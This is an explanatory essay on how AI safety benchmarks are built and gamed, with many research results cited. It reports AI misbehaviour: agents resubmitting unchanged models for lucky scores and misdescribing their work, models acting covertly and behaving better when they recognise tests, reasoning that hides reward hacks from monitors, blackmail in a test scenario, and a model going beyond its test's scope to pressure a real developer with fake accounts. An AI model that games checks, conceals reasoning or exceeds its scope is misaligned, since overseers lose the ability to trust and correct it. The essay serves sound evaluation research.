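Benchmarks often have vague aims. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned a benchmark and language models in the title or abstract. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers removed the ones that didn't introduce a suitable new benchmark, leaving 445. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

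Yu and colleagues covered only safety benchmarks. They searched conference papers and preprints for words such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming" together with "benchmark", then coded the results in batches until further batches revealed no new patterns. This happened after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The method works well for finding problems but less well for measuring how common they are, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as rough trends.

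Bean and colleagues found that 78 percent of papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, for targets such as "harmlessness". Only 38 percent of the safety benchmarks tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

Only 16 percent of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Among the 210 safety benchmarks, 79 percent relied mainly on a pass or fail rate. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels.

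In both reviews, the benchmarks had narrow coverage. Fewer than 10 percent of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the safety benchmarks, 81 percent tested only for risks that were already known and understood, 68 percent used single exchanges with no follow-up, and only 34 percent stated which risks they left out.

ImageNet would also have failed some of these checks, but its rankings of models held up, so a benchmark that does poorly in these reviews may still be useful for comparing models. A poor result matters more when people treat the benchmark's score as an estimate of harm.

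Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. It refused 80.6 percent of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8 percent of those involving violence or extremism, which looks like similar performance. But in a public collection of real conversations, 5.93 percent of queries involved sexual content and 0.79 percent involved violence or extremism. Multiplying the share of requests the model did not refuse by how often people make them gives

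- sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 5.93% = 1.15% of queries
- violence or extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.79% = 0.12% of queries

By this estimate, users would get the first kind of content about ten times as often as the second. (These figures are from the appendix; a table in the main text swaps the two refusal rates.) The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and it doesn't account for how harmful each answer is. It is still closer to what a company needs to know than the refusal rate alone.

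### The precedent of tiny pixel changes

The closest precedent for a safety field built around a shared test is research on adversarial robustness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Much of the work on preventing this settled on one problem, which uses CIFAR-10's small photographs and allows each colour value of a pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly after the worst allowed change:

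robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_δ 1[f(x_i + δ) = y_i].

Here f is the model, x_i is a picture with the label y_i, and δ is a change within the limit. The bracket counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single change that causes an error reduces the score for that picture to 0. Nobody can try every change, so testers search for ones that cause errors, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Researchers who tested their own defences often reported inflated results for this reason.

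*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same strong set of searches for inputs that fool it. It also restricts which models can enter, to keep out defences that only make such inputs harder to find. This made results comparable and inflated claims easier to detect. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), *RobustBench* is the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

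Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly. A 2019 model scores 59.5 percent, and CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a list of results that may lack recent records, gives 66.1 percent for a 2021 model and 71.1 percent for a 2023 model. Ordinary networks had already passed 98 percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by 2019. Robust models are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, and *VanillaBench* reports that this gap has narrowed but remains substantial.

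This problem would have passed the check in "Safetywashing", because among 63 image models trained for robustness, resistance to small changes on ImageNet had a −41.8 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already recommended studying robustness partly because it measures a form of progress separate from ordinary performance, but a test can be independent of ability without measuring security.

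*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that papers on defences mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. These games assume that an attacker starts with a given picture and must keep the altered version almost identical to it. Real attackers seldom face that limit. For example, viewers of an illegally streamed boxing match don't mind if the picture looks altered, as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues wanted anyone who claimed a security benefit to name at least one realistic situation in which the rules they studied would apply.

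The small-change problem does have some bearing on security, because an attacker who can change a picture freely can also change it slightly. A model that fails against small changes is therefore not secure against that attacker, though a model that withstands them may not be secure either. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the problem because it gave researchers a precise definition of success and a way to compare methods, and let them see that they had largely failed to solve even this simplified problem after a decade of work.

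Rando and colleagues think research on attacks against language models has lost this advantage. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

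They also discuss the opposing view that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. They answer that both kinds of work are worthwhile if researchers make clear which they are doing. Showing that a deployed model has a dangerous weakness is useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly. They recommend using narrow problems with precise rules to learn whether defences are improving.

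Newer language models seem harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues accept that ordinary cases may be improving. But attackers can still get most models to produce harmful answers, and researchers can't reliably measure how much harder this has become without agreed limits on what an attacker may do.

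## What happens when models are trained against alignment tests

To find out what happens to a safety test once developers try to raise scores on it, someone has to train a model to do better on the test and then check the model's behaviour in some other way. Comparing finished models can show that two tests disagree, but not what happens to a test when models are trained against it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten failures, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. AI agents, all instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did the research. Each agent tried to fix one failure in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried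 again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Every failure had its own set of tests:

- Hill-climbing benchmarks, three to five per failure, are the tests whose scores the agents tried to raise.
- A held-out benchmark, one per failure, is a test kept from the agents to check whether the gain is general.
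- Capability benchmarks check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. The same three served for all ten failures, and they cover general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

The agents' score on a hill-climbing benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the agents' training. On one test of hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support), the baseline was 0.577. Raising the score to 0.80 would close 0.223/0.423, or 53 percent, of the gap.

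Chen and colleagues combined the hill-climbing benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n benchmark scores and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 percent, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by specialising in the easiest test.

The agents knew the names of the hill-climbing benchmarks, the model's baseline score on each, and a one-line hint about what would improve it. They never saw the questions or answers. A separate program tested each trained model and returned only overall scores, and another instance of Claude read the agents' code to check that they hadn't used benchmark data. These measures can't remove anything Claude had already learned about these public benchmarks from its training text.

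The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents knew a held-out test existed. According to the main text, their briefing never mentioned it, but the appendix describes a note telling them that an unseen benchmark would re-test their methods. An agent with that note has less reason to overfit to the visible tests.

### What carried over to the held-out tests

For all ten failures, the method with the highest hill-climbing score also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the ones used for hill-climbing.

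| Failure | Some of the hill-climbing tests | Held-out test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | A new dataset in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | An unseen family of attacks with a different grader |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tensor Trust | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |
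| Deception | Three parts of MASK | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violations | PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench, on European data law |
| Reward hacking | Questions about tampering with a grading scheme | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
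| Concealing uncertainty | AbstentionBench | Science questions |

Beating the original model is a low bar, since only part of the gain has to carry over. The gains on the hill-climbing tests also varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82 percent of the gap, while the full set-up closed between 23 and 29 percent in single runs on sycophancy (agreeing with the user).

The held-out tests were also fairly close to the tests the agents had optimised, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that involved the same mechanism. For example, a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone told it to, and a fix for the first need not help with the second. The researchers trained and tested only on lying under pressure. For power seeking, they tested on new games from the same collection. This is rather like ImageNetV2, whose new examples were built in much the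 same way as the originals. Such a test can catch a model that has fitted particular games, but probably not one that has learned patterns in how the games were written.

Chen and colleagues ran a more independent check with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. From the leading methods for each failure, they picked the one with the best held-out score and tested it in Petri conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models behaved better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Because the held-out score had helped to choose the method, Chen and colleagues treat it as validation data and Petri as the real test. ImageNet researchers lost this distinction when they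 used the validation set both to choose methods and to test them.

Petri scores generally improved as the hill-climbing scores rose, so the tests kept tracking the behaviour they were supposed to measure over the range these agents explored. That range was limited, with short training runs and two days of search. Nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

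### What the capability tests missed

The capability check disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on one of the three tests fell entirely below the original model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method.

The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check Chen and colleagues used, but the consistent decline is hard to attribute to chance. If training had no real effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten independent scores would all fall about once in a thousand times. The scores are not fully independent, because several failures share a base model. The agents very probably gave up some usefulness for safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their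 check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

The winning safety scores are also slightly too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating, out of 1,601 in total (2.4 percent). In other flagged attempts, agents imitated a benchmark's format or misdescribed what they were doing. One lucky rerun ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but no flagged attempt became a reported result.

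### One test or several

Chen and colleagues also had agents hill-climb a single benchmark instead of three to five, and the gains did not generalise. This may be the paper's most useful result for a field deciding how many tests to build itself around. It suggests that the success on held-out tests depended on making the agents satisfy several different tests of the same failure at once. The jailbreak set, for instance, disguised harmful requests in three different ways, so a model that had learned to spot only one disguise would still have failed.

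Two methods with similar scores on several tests can generalise differently. In another experiment, agents could submit a method only if a judge considered it novel enough. The novel methods matched or beat the others on the hill-climbing score. When tested with Petri, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual method, while the one for sycophancy did worse.

Fixing a model's behaviour in a known test scenario can be difficult even when developers control the training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model. At Google DeepMind, filtering out examples that showed a bad behaviour was often surprisingly ineffective at preventing it. One of the behaviours was blackmail in a well-known test scenario that Engels and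 Nanda call highly contrived. Removing certain small sets of prompts didn't stop the blackmail, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the answers did. They still don't know which features of the examples pass the behaviour on, so a developer who deletes everything that resembles the test may leave the cause in place.

Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data to improve all ten behaviours at once. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

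This time the agent optimised for Petri, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. The 65 percent covers the ten chosen failures and doesn't show that the resulting model was nearly as well aligned as the released one. Chen and colleagues did add one safeguard that their main experiment lacked: they rejected any method that made the model noticeably more aware of being tested.

### Training against covert behaviour

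Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment, run with Apollo Research, in which training reduced bad behaviour but also increased evaluation awareness. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else.

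The two groups measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, so the models couldn't do well just by remembering the training scenarios.

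Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. On a separate test of conversations like those ChatGPT has with real users, deception fell only by about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable because the methods differ, and it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models recognised the artificial environments as tests more often.

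The trained models showed more awareness of being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added such remarks. OpenAI concludes that awareness drives the measured rates "at least in part".

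A simple calculation gives a sense of how large that part could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r,

where a is the share of tests that it recognises and r is its rate of covert actions in the rest. For o3, the measured rate fell to about 3 percent of its original value. If training had changed only awareness, the share of tests that o3 failed to recognise would also have had to fall to 3 percent of its original value. That means that even if o3 had recognised no tests before training, it would have had to recognise 97 percent of them afterwards. If r had halved as well, the share of unrecognised tests would still have had to fall by 94 percent.

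So awareness would have to be very high to explain most of the improvement, and some of the fall in covert actions was probably real. But the real improvement could be far less than thirtyfold. Counting remarks about tests in a model's reasoning also gives only a lower limit on awareness, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Ulurmak and Kurban want any claim about evaluation awareness to state the test conditions, the number of cases in the denominator, and how the researchers scored them.

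Avoiding the anti-deception training wouldn't solve this problem. OpenAI found that models also became more aware of being tested during ordinary training to make them more capable. Scores on an unchanged safety test could therefore improve with each new model even if the models behaved the same outside tests.

### Two explanations for better behaviour

The same uncertainty came up in 2026 over a model that had caused real harm during a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

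In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI was testing the model's skill, so the evidence about its alignment was a by-product.

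Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of being evaluated. This matters for deciding whether to release a newer model, because only the first explanation gives a reason to expect good behaviour in use. Rerunning the same scenario more times would measure the difference between the models more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

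### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Researchers who suspect that a model is behaving well only for the test can look for evidence in its chain of thought, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did. This works only while the reasoning stays informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally made the reasoning less informative.

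The run was meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

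- The frequency of words related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 percent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If hacks rose in line with those features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On that rough estimate, the 61 percent fall in hacking-related words came mostly from the model writing less about its shortcuts.

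In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The result is a clearer case of Goodhart's law than most of those from ImageNet, because Google measured both the model's words and its behaviour, and could compare training with and without the penalty on reasoning. Dragan and Popa's post presents the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

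A similar problem can arise when the penalty applies to actions. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to use the hacks the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and delete those after training. In their experiments this prevented hacks, including ones the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

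Researchers are also starting to measure whether training makes models care about the grader itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test in which a model reads invented documents about what its grader likes and what some other authority, such as its users or the law, likes. They ran it on versions of a model from different stages of training and tracked whom each version tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training against a score, and did not find the effect. Whatever the original experiment detected is therefore not an inevitable result of such training.

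Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how misaligned traits arise have so far been mostly qualitative, and the co-authors hope such measurements will settle some of them.

### What a good result can support

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer uses such results in practice. It argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely, and claims that Anthropic's models very probably don't have severe undetected misalignment. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how it trained the current models, as well as its alignment tests. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation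 awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

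If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, good test results will become less reassuring as it gets more capable, even if the results stay the same. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

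Apollo Research wants developers to support four separate claims before they continue to build more advanced models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets these out for one danger, a model that tries to subvert its developers' control:

1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, found no tendency towards it.
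3. The model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A benchmark score can support only the second claim, and raising the score can weaken the support for the others. A penalty like the one in Google's accidental run might improve a model's results on tests that rely on its written reasoning, while making subversive reasoning harder to detect. Cheng adds that developers may not know how far to trust that reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't yet exist.
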